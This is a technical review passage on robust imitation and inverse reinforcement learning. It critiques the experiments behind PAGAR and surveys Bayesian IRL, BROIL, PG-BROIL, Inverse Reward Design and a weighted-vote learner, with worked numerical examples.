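Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in small mazes and on simulated robots. In the mazes, the agent either reaches a target or fails to, so these results are direct evidence about task failure. On most of the robot tasks, PAGAR reached about the same return as older methods in fewer training iterations. This suggests that PAGAR learns faster, but it doesn't show that PAGAR avoids a wrong reward.

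### Mazes with ten demonstrations and with one

The mazes come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, on a 6-by-6 grid, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach the target. In SimpleCrossing S9N1, on a 9-by-9 grid, it has to find the gap in a wall. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. MiniGrid's own reward is zero unless the agent reaches the target, and decreases the longer the agent takes. The learners have no access to this reward, which is used only to score their policies. The expert's ten demonstrations averaged a reward of 0.92 in DoorKey and 0.93 in SimpleCrossing.

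Zhou and Li added PAGAR to GAIL and VAIL and compared them with plain GAIL, plain VAIL and IQ-Learn, a method that learns the long-run value of each action without training a separate reward. With ten demonstrations, the PAGAR versions reached high returns in fewer training steps than the baselines. With one demonstration, Zhou and Li compared only VAIL with and without PAGAR, and the PAGAR version again needed far fewer steps.

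Zhou and Li present these results as learning curves, without a table of final returns or the number of random seeds. The curves also combine success with speed, so an average return of 0.46 could come from a policy that reaches the target as fast as the expert half the time, or from one that always gets there slowly. With a single demonstration, the results may depend heavily on which one the learner gets, and Zhou and Li do not report repeating the test with others.

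The mazes are still a reasonable place to look for a benefit from hedging. The layout changes every episode, so ten demonstrations cover at most ten layouts, and a learner that copies the expert's actions may fail in the others.

The maze runs also use a threshold that allows more than the best-fitting reward, though how much more depends on whether the code sums or averages the two terms in GAIL's loss. PAGAR with GAIL requires the discriminator's loss to be at most 1.2. If the code sums the terms, a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so it is excluded. But once the antagonist behaves like the expert, no discriminator can get its loss below 1.39, so none meets the threshold. The penalty weight λ then grows by about 20% per iteration, and the reward is trained more and more on the ordinary GAIL loss. If the code averages the terms, the discriminator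 that outputs 1/2 for everything has a loss of 0.69 and always passes. The threshold for VAIL, 0.8, also lies between 0.69 and 1.39.

### The discriminator's output and the reward

PAGAR's advantage in the mazes could also come from the formula that turns the discriminator's output D into a reward. GAIL's original reward is −log D, which is never negative. The PAGAR version uses

r(s, a) = log( π_A(a|s)/D(s, a) − π_A(a|s) ),

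where π_A is the antagonist, and this can be negative. Suppose D is 1/2 everywhere and the antagonist takes the action half of the time. GAIL's formula gives about +0.69 per step, and the PAGAR formula gives −0.69.

This difference in sign matters because a maze episode ends when the agent reaches the target. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.69 per step collects about 6.6 points if it reaches the target in 10 steps and 44 if it wanders for 100. GAIL's formula can therefore reward the agent for staying away from the target, while a negative reward per step encourages it to finish. If the GAIL baseline kept its original formula, which Zhou and Li don't make clear, some of PAGAR's advantage may come from this difference rather than from hedging. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a 2026 paper that automatically searches for better formulas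 of this kind, notes that researchers have largely overlooked how the choice of formula affects training and final performance.

Zhou and Li did test a different change to the discriminator, comparing a sigmoid output layer with a categorical one. A sigmoid layer gives each action its own value between 0 and 1. A categorical layer makes the values for all actions in a state sum to 1, so with four actions they always average 1/4. The categorical discriminator can mark one action as more expert-like than another, but it can't mark every action in a state as unlike the expert's. In DoorKey and in a crossing maze with more walls, PAGAR with GAIL needed fewer samples than GAIL with either layer.

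This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on one family of rewards, but it doesn't show which rewards in the family the protagonist needs to train against, because the two layers change both the baseline's rewards and PAGAR's.

### Simulated robots

The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the score is the simulator's default reward, which for walking robots mostly measures forward speed. Zhou and Li compared PAGAR with f-IRL, a method that infers a reward by matching the distribution of states the expert visits, on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Adding PAGAR to f-IRL gave equivalent returns after fewer iterations, with the largest savings on Ant and Walker2d.

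The experiments also compared PAGAR with GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn on five tasks, using 10 demonstrations each for Walker2d, InvertedPendulum and Swimmer, and 100 each for HalfCheetah and Hopper. PAGAR's final returns were similar to GAIL's and VAIL's. IQ-Learn did poorly on Walker2d but beat all the others by a large margin on another task, apparently HalfCheetah (the sentence reporting this result doesn't name the task). The comparison with IQ-Learn is uneven because it updates its policy at every step of practice, while the other methods update once per iteration of 2,048 steps.

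The largest reduction in training iterations that Zhou and Li quantify is on HalfCheetah, where PAGAR needed half as many as GAIL and VAIL. But PAGAR runs two policies in each iteration, so if each policy takes 2,048 steps, PAGAR takes the same total number of steps as the other two methods. Zhou and Li also do not say whether the curves that count time steps, including those for the mazes, count the antagonist's steps.

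The settings also make hedging an unlikely cause of the faster learning. In nearly all the GAIL and VAIL robot runs, the threshold was δ* and λ was fixed at 1,000, so the reward was trained with a thousand times as much weight on the ordinary discriminator loss as on widening the antagonist's lead. A simpler explanation is that the protagonist learns from two sets of trajectories per iteration, its own and the antagonist's, while a GAIL policy learns only from its own.

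### Learning from stored data

In the offline tests, the learner works only from recorded data and can't practise in the environment. Zhou and Li gave it expert recordings as demonstrations, plus recordings of random behaviour, then scored the finished policy by running it in the simulator. They compared RECOIL, an existing offline method, with a version that adds PAGAR. The scores are averages over four seeds, on the usual scale for these data sets, where 100 represents expert performance.

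| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the seeds, the improvement is about 1.4 standard errors on HalfCheetah, 2.4 on Ant and 3.1 on Hopper. With only four runs per method, a difference needs to be around 3 standard errors to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Only the Hopper improvement reaches that threshold, by a small margin.

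On HalfCheetah, the change in spread is more striking than the change in the average, but a single bad run could explain both changes. For example, three runs at 90 and one at 54 would give an average of 81 and a standard deviation of 18. Preventing occasional collapses would be valuable, but showing that PAGAR does so would take many more than four runs.

It is also doubtful whether this version hedges. It has no threshold δ. It adds an adversarial loss, multiplied by 0.001, to RECOIL's usual loss. As printed, the adversarial loss is

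E_expert[ r · max(0, π_P/π_A) ] + E_offline[ r · min(0, π_P/π_A) ],

where π_P is the protagonist. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the second minimum is always zero and the whole second term vanishes. What remains pushes down the reward for the expert's own actions, most strongly where the protagonist takes them more often than the antagonist. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would give both terms a purpose, and the code may do that.

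RECOIL normally learns action values directly, and the PAGAR version replaces them with an explicit reward plus the value of the next state. Zhou and Li don't report results for this change without an antagonist, so the change could account for some of the difference.

### Comparisons that are missing

Zhou and Li don't report the most useful control, in the mazes or on the robots, which would give GAIL an antagonist and shared trajectories but train the reward only on GAIL's usual loss. If this version learned as fast as PAGAR for the same total number of steps, the second policy would explain the gain. If PAGAR still did better, especially in final success rate, that would be evidence for hedging across candidate rewards.

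The experiments also don't vary δ within any of these tasks. In the example with states 2 and 6, one can calculate how far δ has to fall before the policy passes. Maze runs with δ ranging from δ* down to a very loose threshold would show whether success improves as the candidate set widens and where it starts to fall again.

The experiments also do not measure whether the learned rewards are task-aligned, meaning that every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. Researchers could check this directly in a maze by saving policies with known success rates, calculating their returns under the rewards that the adversary picks, and seeing whether the successful policies earn more. Although GAIL can be seen as a game against a set of rewards, the experiments include no method designed for hedging, such as Syed and Schapire's MWAL or Huang and colleagues' maximin learner.

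The work appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a peer-reviewed conference, and the code is public. Zhou and Li ran everything on one desktop computer with a modest graphics card, so others should be able to repeat the experiments without expensive hardware. There seems to be no independent replication and no follow-up study from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

### How changed dynamics distort an inferred reward

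Zhou and Li cite a 2021 result by Viano and colleagues that a learner's regret under the expert's reward can grow with the difference in dynamics between the two environments. This can happen when the learner mistakes a limit of the new environment for a preference of the expert.

Suppose a robot can stay put for 0 points or go through a door to a charger worth 2 points. A maximum-entropy expert goes through the door 88% of the time. In a new building the door sticks, and an attempt succeeds only 90% of the time. If maximum-entropy IRL compares the old demonstrations with behaviour in the new building, it fits a reward under which the robot still reaches the charger on 88% of runs. The robot would have to try the door 98% of the time, so the inferred value of the charger rises from 2 points to about 4.25. If attempts succeeded only 80% of the time, no value would be high enough to match the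 demonstrations.

Under the inferred reward, the robot should accept 3 points' worth of damage to reach a charger with certainty, but under the true reward it should not.

Widening the set readmits the true reward, but this may not help much. The best-fitting reward scores about −0.10 on the IRL objective and the true one about −0.19, so a threshold of δ = −0.2 admits both. It also admits every charger value from about 1.9 to 10.4. Accepting the damage then has a maximum regret of about 1.1, and refusing it has a maximum regret of 7.4. The minimax-regret robot accepts the damage on about 87% of runs, because refusing it would cause the most regret under the exaggerated rewards in the set. The hedge still mostly fails with the true reward in the set, because only the threshold limits the candidates' scale from above.

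### Transfer between mazes

Zhou and Li tested transfer using ten demonstrations from the crossing maze S9N1. They trained the learners in S9N2 and S9N3, which have more walls, and in FourRooms. They call this zero-shot because the learners get no demonstrations from the new mazes, although the policies still train there. They report that PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, citing the curves for S9N2 and S9N3.

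This is the most relevant of the PAGAR results. The expert's visits in S9N1 may be impossible to match in a maze with three walls, and the discriminator can identify the learner's trajectories just from views of walls that the expert never faced. A reward for reaching the target would still be useful in that maze. We would expect this result if PAGAR's candidate set included such rewards, but Zhou and Li didn't check whether it did, and the formula for turning D into a reward could have the same effect.

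The change between mazes is also fairly mild. The layout differs, but turning and moving forward work as before, and many of the agent's local views look the same in both. The test doesn't cover a robot whose wheels slip or whose controls respond differently.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) approach transfer without a set of rewards. They choose one reward by convention, then try to limit the effect of errors in estimating it. They also solve a minimax problem, but the maximising player chooses functions that test whether the estimated values satisfy the required equations, and no player chooses a reward.

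They assume a maximum-entropy expert in the original environment, called the source, and a learner with transition data from the new one, the target. To pick one reward among the many that fit, the user fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In a medical setting, for instance, the user can fix the reward for giving no treatment.

Hao and colleagues solve both sets of equations together, which in effect corrects for error in the estimated source reward. The more obvious procedure, estimating the source reward first and then planning with it in the target, carries that error into the target reward. A simplified source equation with one unknown, q = 1 + 0.9q, shows how the correction works. Its solution is 10. If training stops early at q = 9.5, the right-hand side is 9.55, so the equation is off by 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, and adding this to 9.5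 recovers 10.

The correction can't fix an error in the equation itself. If poor data on transitions had changed the 0.9 to 0.89, the same procedure would give 9.09. Hao and colleagues prove that the joint method removes the leading effect of incomplete fitting, but errors in the estimated transitions remain. They caution that the method may not be better in every finite sample.

The experiments used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and results were averaged over 10 data sets with 10 seeds each. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the least random of the target policies, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in state values from the two-stage method's 83.38 to 6.74. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168 because the two-stage method was already choosing nearly the right actions, and most of its value error came from misjudging how good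 those actions were.

PAGAR is meant to handle uncertainty about which reward is right, while the joint method is meant to handle errors in estimating a reward after the user has settled that question. If giving no treatment harms some patients but the user fixes the reward for no treatment at zero for everyone, the inferred reward can still explain the source doctors' behaviour perfectly. It then differs from the true reward by a shaping term that contains the source's transition probabilities. More data and better fitting would not remove this term, and it can change which treatment looks best in a hospital where patients respond differently.

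## Training against a posterior distribution of rewards

PAGAR uses a threshold δ to either include or exclude each reward. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate reward a probability, which depends on how well the reward explains the demonstrations. A learner can then give more weight to more plausible rewards.

### From demonstrations to weighted rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before the learner sees any demonstrations. They model the expert as someone who usually, but not always, picks good actions. In the form that Brown and colleagues use, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is

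P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q_r(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_r(s, b)).

Q_r(s, a) is the return under r from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the expert prefers better actions. The posterior, or updated probability of each reward, is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of every demonstrated action under that reward, then rescaled so that the total over all rewards is 1.

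Suppose β = 1 and two rewards start out equally likely. Under the first, the expert's action is 2 points better than the alternative, so the expert would choose it 88% of the time. Under the second, it is 1 point worse, so the expert would choose it 27% of the time. The probability of the first reward rises to 0.77 after the learner sees the expert choose this action once, and to 0.97 after three such choices.

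The learner can't list infinitely many possible rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk over rewards. At each step the algorithm proposes a reward near the current one. It moves there if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, so the learner can treat the visited rewards as equally likely candidates.

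Each step needs the optimal action values for a new reward, which normally means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces computation by keeping the current optimal policy and planning again only when the new reward makes some other action better. They prove that if rewards are no larger than about 1/N, where N is the number of states, the walk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as N². But the bound also contains a constant, which is about 2 × 10^17 for β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1/N, so it is of little use for estimating practical running times.

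### Training on the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret. The learner can therefore average the reward samples and run ordinary reinforcement learning once, as under the highest-mean rule. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, this approach lost less return than Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm.

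But the average discards the spread of the candidate rewards. Suppose one region of floor is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and another is worth +67 or −100 with the same probabilities. Both average 0.2, so a learner trained on the mean values them equally.

### The BROIL objective

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), adds the worst outcomes back. It chooses the policy that maximises

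λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of return),

where CVaR is the average over the worst fraction q of the posterior. The designer sets λ between 0, which considers only the worst cases, and 1, which gives ordinary training on the mean reward.

For a known environment with finitely many states, this is a linear programme. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure x, the cut-off σ and a shortfall z_i for each sampled reward. It maximises

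λ Σ_i p_i U_i(x) + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/q) Σ_i p_i z_i ],

where U_i(x) is the return of x under r_i, subject to

- z_i ≥ σ − U_i(x) and z_i ≥ 0 for every sample i;
- Σ_a x(s, a) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the probability p_0(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfall term, which would reward shortfalls without limit.) The visits in the solution then determine the policy.

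BROIL can apply this objective either to the policy's return (the absolute version) or to the policy's return minus the expert's (the baseline version). The baseline version makes departures from the expert riskier wherever their value varies across the sampled reward functions.

### A case with three reward samples

A robot can reach its charger by a shortcut over red floor or by a detour. The shortcut was closed during the demonstrations, so the expert's detours gave no evidence about red floor.

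| Sample | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: red floor is harmless | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| r2: delay is costly | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| r3: red floor causes damage | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |

The mean return is 7.4 for the shortcut and 5.2 for the detour. Over the worst 40% of the probability, the shortcut averages (0.2·0 + 0.2·8)/0.4 = 4 and the detour averages (0.3·2 + 0.1·6)/0.4 = 3. Taking the shortcut on 3/7 of runs and the detour on the rest returns an average of about 4.57 under both r2 and r3, which raises the worst-40% average to the same value.

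Starting from that mixture, raising the probability of taking the shortcut adds 2.2 to the mean and subtracts 1 from CVaR per unit of probability. The absolute version therefore always takes the shortcut if λ is above about 0.31, and uses the mixture if λ is below that.

The baseline version subtracts the detour's returns, so the shortcut scores +4, +6 and −8 and the detour scores zero. The shortcut's worst-40% average is −2. With this version, the policy takes the detour when λ is below about 0.48.

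If r3's probability fell to 0.001 and r1's rose to 0.699, the absolute version would always take the shortcut for any λ, while maximin would still take it in only 3/7 of runs.

### BROIL's experiments

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a problem of when to replace machine parts. The machine ages through four stages, and leaving old parts in place usually costs little but occasionally costs a lot. They drew 2,000 rewards from a prior and treated the worst 1% as the tail. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced expected return and greatly improved returns in the tail, although the tail was only 20 samples.

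The second test was a grid with white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white, which suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much. The policy trained on the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells. With λ = 0, the baseline version avoided red entirely, while the absolute version crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum-entropy IRL and with a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's maximin game. They allowed weights of either sign in the game, so the goal became matching the demonstrator's feature totals. The resulting policy avoided red, but acted so randomly that it was often slow to finish. The maximum-entropy policy also acted randomly and sometimes crossed red.

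BROIL beat both of them on expected return and CVaR. But the scores came from the same posterior samples that BROIL optimises, and no other policy can beat an exact BROIL solution with λ strictly between 0 and 1 on both measures. So the comparison shows only how large the difference is on this grid. A fairer test of hedging would draw a true reward separately and measure how often each policy fails under it.

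Solving the linear programme for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. That time excludes drawing the posterior samples, which usually requires planning repeatedly.

### PG-BROIL and continuous control

The linear programme needs a table of states and known transition probabilities. PG-BROIL, by Javed and colleagues, optimises the same objective by policy gradient, which adjusts a neural network so that better actions become more likely. Each update has four steps:

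1. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate each return U_i.
3. Find σ*, the return where the worst fraction ends, by trying each U_i in turn.
4. Update the policy, giving each action the weight

Σ_i p_i A_i(s, a) · [ λ + ((1 − λ)/q) · 1(U_i ≤ σ*) ].

A_i(s, a) is the action's advantage under r_i, and 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every reward contributes through λ, and those under which the policy currently does badly contribute an extra amount. Scoring a trajectory under 20 rewards instead of one takes more computation but no more interaction with the environment, so the method works with standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, and it can handle continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics.

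When a reward lies only partly inside the worst fraction, the formula wrongly counts that reward's whole probability. In the three-sample example, if the robot takes the shortcut on more than 3/7 of runs, only 0.2 of r2's 0.3 probability belongs to the worst 40%, but the formula uses all 0.3. It then estimates that taking the shortcut more often raises CVaR at a rate of (0.3·6 − 0.2·8)/0.4 = 0.5, when CVaR falls at a rate of 1. Even with λ = 0, the policy would move toward always taking the shortcut.

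The corrected formula counts only the part of the probability that belongs to the tail. With many equally likely samples the error is usually small, but one test, balancing a pole, used seven rewards and a 5% tail, so the formula gave the worst reward about 2.9 times its intended weight in the CVaR term. Javed and colleagues do not discuss this problem, though they report unstable training with λ near zero and suspect that the sharp cut-off at σ* causes it.

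### Results with ranked demonstrations

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with a known prior. A simulated point robot could cross a grey region that was worth 5 points per step on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. Lowering λ moved the robot from a straight path to one that almost entirely avoided the region. Training at λ = 0 produced worse mean return and CVaR than training at λ = 0.2.

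They then inferred posteriors from a few pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labelled. In TrashBot, which had three labelled pairs, a robot should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm should touch a target. A red region sometimes lay in the way during training and testing, and the demonstrations never entered it. The table gives averages per episode.

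| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Risk-averse GAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

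The first three methods saw only the better demonstration of each pair, at least in TrashBot, so comparing PG-BROIL with the posterior mean is more informative. The posterior-mean method uses the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL but does not hedge. In an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and none of the other five methods scored above 1.7.

In TrashBot, the mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting rubbish and to staying in the white area. The rubbish lies in the white area, so a perfect optimiser of the mean reward would also collect plenty of it. Javed and colleagues think the learner trained on the best-fitting reward, which also gave white a small positive weight, got stuck earning easy reward there. Some sampled rewards penalised white, so PG-BROIL could not rely on that easy reward. Its advantage may therefore come partly from easier training, not only from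 protection against a wrong reward.

Reacher is better evidence for hedging, because the samples disagreed about whether the red region was good or bad. Their mean weight for the region was positive, so the risk-neutral policy, which was trained on the mean, entered it. The demonstrations contained no information about red. If the posterior spread red's weight evenly between −1 and 1, its mean would be zero, and the mean of 20 independent samples would typically differ from zero by about 0.13. Part of the risk-neutral policy's failure could therefore be sampling noise.

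The best λ varied widely between tasks. Javed and colleagues report λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for boxing, and they describe the TrashBot and boxing values as the best they found. A designer without access to the true score could not choose λ this way. Javed and colleagues also found that λ made little or no difference when the tail covered 20% or more of the probability.

### A designer's reward as evidence

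*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning when a person has written a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. It treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. The proxy may omit anything that did not occur there.

They assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in training. If w is a list of true feature weights and φ̃ is the feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, then

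P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy that the designer could have written. Suppose the training environment has no lava. Every proxy then produces a lava total of zero, so the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). The posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of exactly zero.

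Computing Z(w) exactly would require planning for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some proxies or pretend that the robot saw β demonstrations with totals φ̃ and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

Their planner then maximises the return under the worst sampled weights. It can choose the worst sample once for the whole trajectory or separately for each step. Suppose one sample scores grass +1 and gravel −1, and another does the reverse. A path with one cell of each scores 0 under both samples, but −2 if the planner takes the worst score at each step. The per-step version is equivalent to ordinary planning with a single, very pessimistic reward function, which may not match any sample. It worked better in their tests, probably because a single sample rarely contained the worst value for every type of terrain.

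Because the planner uses a maximin rule, it also needs a reference point to fix the offset of each reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried fixing the value of the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the trajectories available under each reward. The training average worked best, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where the designer plans for dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map is lava. A robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward often drove through lava, while the robot that used the posterior mostly avoided it. The second robot also mostly avoided lava when it observed only 50 raw sensor readings per cell, with no feature for lava. It did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

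In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The posterior couldn't distinguish between rewards based on either sensor, so the cautious planner went to a target that both sensors recognised. The cleaning robot that had seen chargers only on red tiles faces the same ambiguity, and this planner would favour a charger on a red tile if one were available.

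The experiment favours caution because the unfamiliar terrain is always harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer about uncertain cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a related method that combines evidence from separate proxy rewards, one designed for each training environment. The method then plans with the mean reward, so it reduces the uncertainty but doesn't hedge against what remains.

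### What the posterior has to get right

A learner with a posterior avoids the extreme pessimism of maximin only if it uses the posterior's probabilities. The lava planner takes the worst of a set of samples, which tends to get worse as the set grows. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the lowest of 10 samples averages −0.82 and the lowest of 1,000 averages −0.998. The average of the worst 5% approaches −0.95 as the number of samples grows.

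Too few samples cause the opposite problem. If a catastrophic reward has a probability of 1%, 20 independent samples miss it 82% of the time. Javed and colleagues keep 20 samples from each posterior and use a 5% tail in TrashBot, so CVaR there depends on a single sampled reward.

Where the demonstrations give no evidence, the hedge relies entirely on the prior. A prior that allowed only positive weights on red floor would make the robot favour crossing it, whatever the values of q and λ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example: if a robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, there may be no linear reward close to the true one.

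A wrong model of the expert does more harm as data accumulate. In the earlier calculation with two rewards, ten repetitions of the same choice would leave the second reward with a probability of about 7 in a million. If the second reward was right and the expert was making the same mistake each time, that reward would still make up almost none of a 5% tail. Maximin over a fixed set that includes the second reward would still guard against poor performance under it.

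The scale of the rewards affects both the inference and the hedge. Multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect on the likelihood as multiplying β by 10, so demonstrations alone can't show whether the rewards are large or the expert is careful. Brown and colleagues fix β at 10 and give every weight vector a length of 1, but the results still depend on the units of each feature. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that feature's totals by 100, so a weight of the same size produces a far larger spread of returns, and distance can then dominate the tail.

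### Posteriors for larger problems

*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still gives MCMC an important role when the posterior has a complicated shape. The obstacle is the planning problem inside each step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids it by sampling optimal action values instead of rewards, because going from values to a reward takes only a subtraction:

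r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ].

If Q(s, a) is 10, the best value in the next state is 8 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 2.8.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines this step with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each action value, and a description of the state and action. These descriptions determine how strongly any two values are correlated. Bajgar and colleagues apply the method to a simulated lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels.

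The correlations matter for hedging because they change the spread of the reward. If Q(s, a) and the best next value each have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of about 2.7. With a correlation of 0.95, it falls to about 0.6. An earlier scalable method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021) kept a single estimate of the action values. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this makes its uncertainty about rewards far too small, so a policy hedged against that posterior would face too few bad cases.

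Bajgar and colleagues' distribution is also approximate, because it treats the maximum of several uncertain values as having a bell-shaped distribution. It is also learned only from the training states, so expert demonstrations alone would leave the uncertainty poorly estimated in unfamiliar states, where a cautious policy needs it most. They therefore recommend adding trajectories from the learner or other non-experts.

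## Learning by a weighted vote of candidate rewards

A Bayesian learner needs a prior and a model of the expert's mistakes. When the task is a single choice, a learner can instead give each candidate reward a voting weight and adjust the weights after each demonstration. If the demonstrations are always right, the learner needs no model of how the expert chooses, and a short proof establishes a limit on how often the learner can be wrong.

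### One right answer out of many

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives a question, gives an answer, and then sees one correct answer from a demonstrator. The question may have many other correct answers, as with a maths problem that has several valid proofs, so when the learner's answer differs from the demonstrator's, it never finds out whether its own was also correct.

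The main application is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on experts' answers to example questions. The usual method is maximum likelihood, a form of behavioural cloning that makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. This trains the model to match how often the demonstrator gives each answer, which can be much harder than answering well.

Suppose there are 2,000 questions with two possible answers each, and every answer is correct. A learner gets full marks without any data. But if the demonstrator arbitrarily favors one answer to each question, 1,000 demonstrations leave at least 1,000 of these preferences unseen, and the learner can only guess them.

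Maximum likelihood can also lead to wrong answers. Suppose 100 answers to a question are acceptable under candidate r1 and 101 under r2, with only one answer, y*, acceptable under both. The true reward is r2, and the demonstrator always gives y*. The learner compares two policies, one for each candidate, that pick uniformly at random from the answers acceptable under that candidate. The policy for r1 gives y* with probability 1/100 and the policy for r2 with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the policy for r1 however many demonstrations there are. That policy is wrong 99% of the time, even though always giving y* would have been correct under either candidate.

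This failure occurs because neither policy is the demonstrator's own. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that maximum likelihood works well when a small, known class of policies includes the demonstrator's. They argue that describing what makes a proof correct is easier than describing how a particular student writes proofs. They prove that, if the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small class of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any policy can be turned into a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give.

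### The doubling vote

The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a weight of 1. A candidate accepts an answer if no other answer earns more under that candidate, and otherwise rejects it. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the candidates that accept it.
2. Give the answer with the highest total.
3. Observe the demonstrated answer, and remove every candidate that rejects it.
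4. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, so step 4 sometimes doubles candidates' weights even when the answer was right. It also doubles the true reward's weight every time the learner makes a mistake.

Suppose a program recommends lunch to a diner who is happy with any vegetarian dish. The program has four candidate reward functions, one each for accepting vegetarian, cheap, spicy and quick dishes. The first menu offers a meat chilli that is cheap, spicy and quick, and a lentil soup that is vegetarian and cheap. The chilli gets 3 votes and the soup 2, so the program wrongly recommends the chilli. The diner orders the soup. The program then removes the spicy and quick candidates, which reject the soup, and doubles the weight of the vegetarian candidate, which accepts only the soup. The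 cheap candidate accepts both dishes, so its weight stays the same.

The next menu has a burger, a mushroom risotto and a vegetable curry, and only the burger is cheap. The burger gets 1 vote and the other two dishes get 2 each. The program recommends the risotto. The diner orders the curry, which removes the candidate that rewards cheap dishes. The recommendation was right even though the diner chose something else.

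| | Vegetarian | Cheap | Spicy | Quick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After the first meal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After the second meal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Why 1,024 candidates allow at most ten mistakes

The proof rests on the fact that the total weight never grows. In any round, let D be the weight of the candidates that accept only the demonstrated answer, L the weight of those that accept only the learner's answer, and B the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so L + B ≥ D + B, and therefore L ≥ D. The update removes L and doubles D, which leaves a total of

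B + 2D ≤ B + D + L.

The right-hand side is at most the total before the update.

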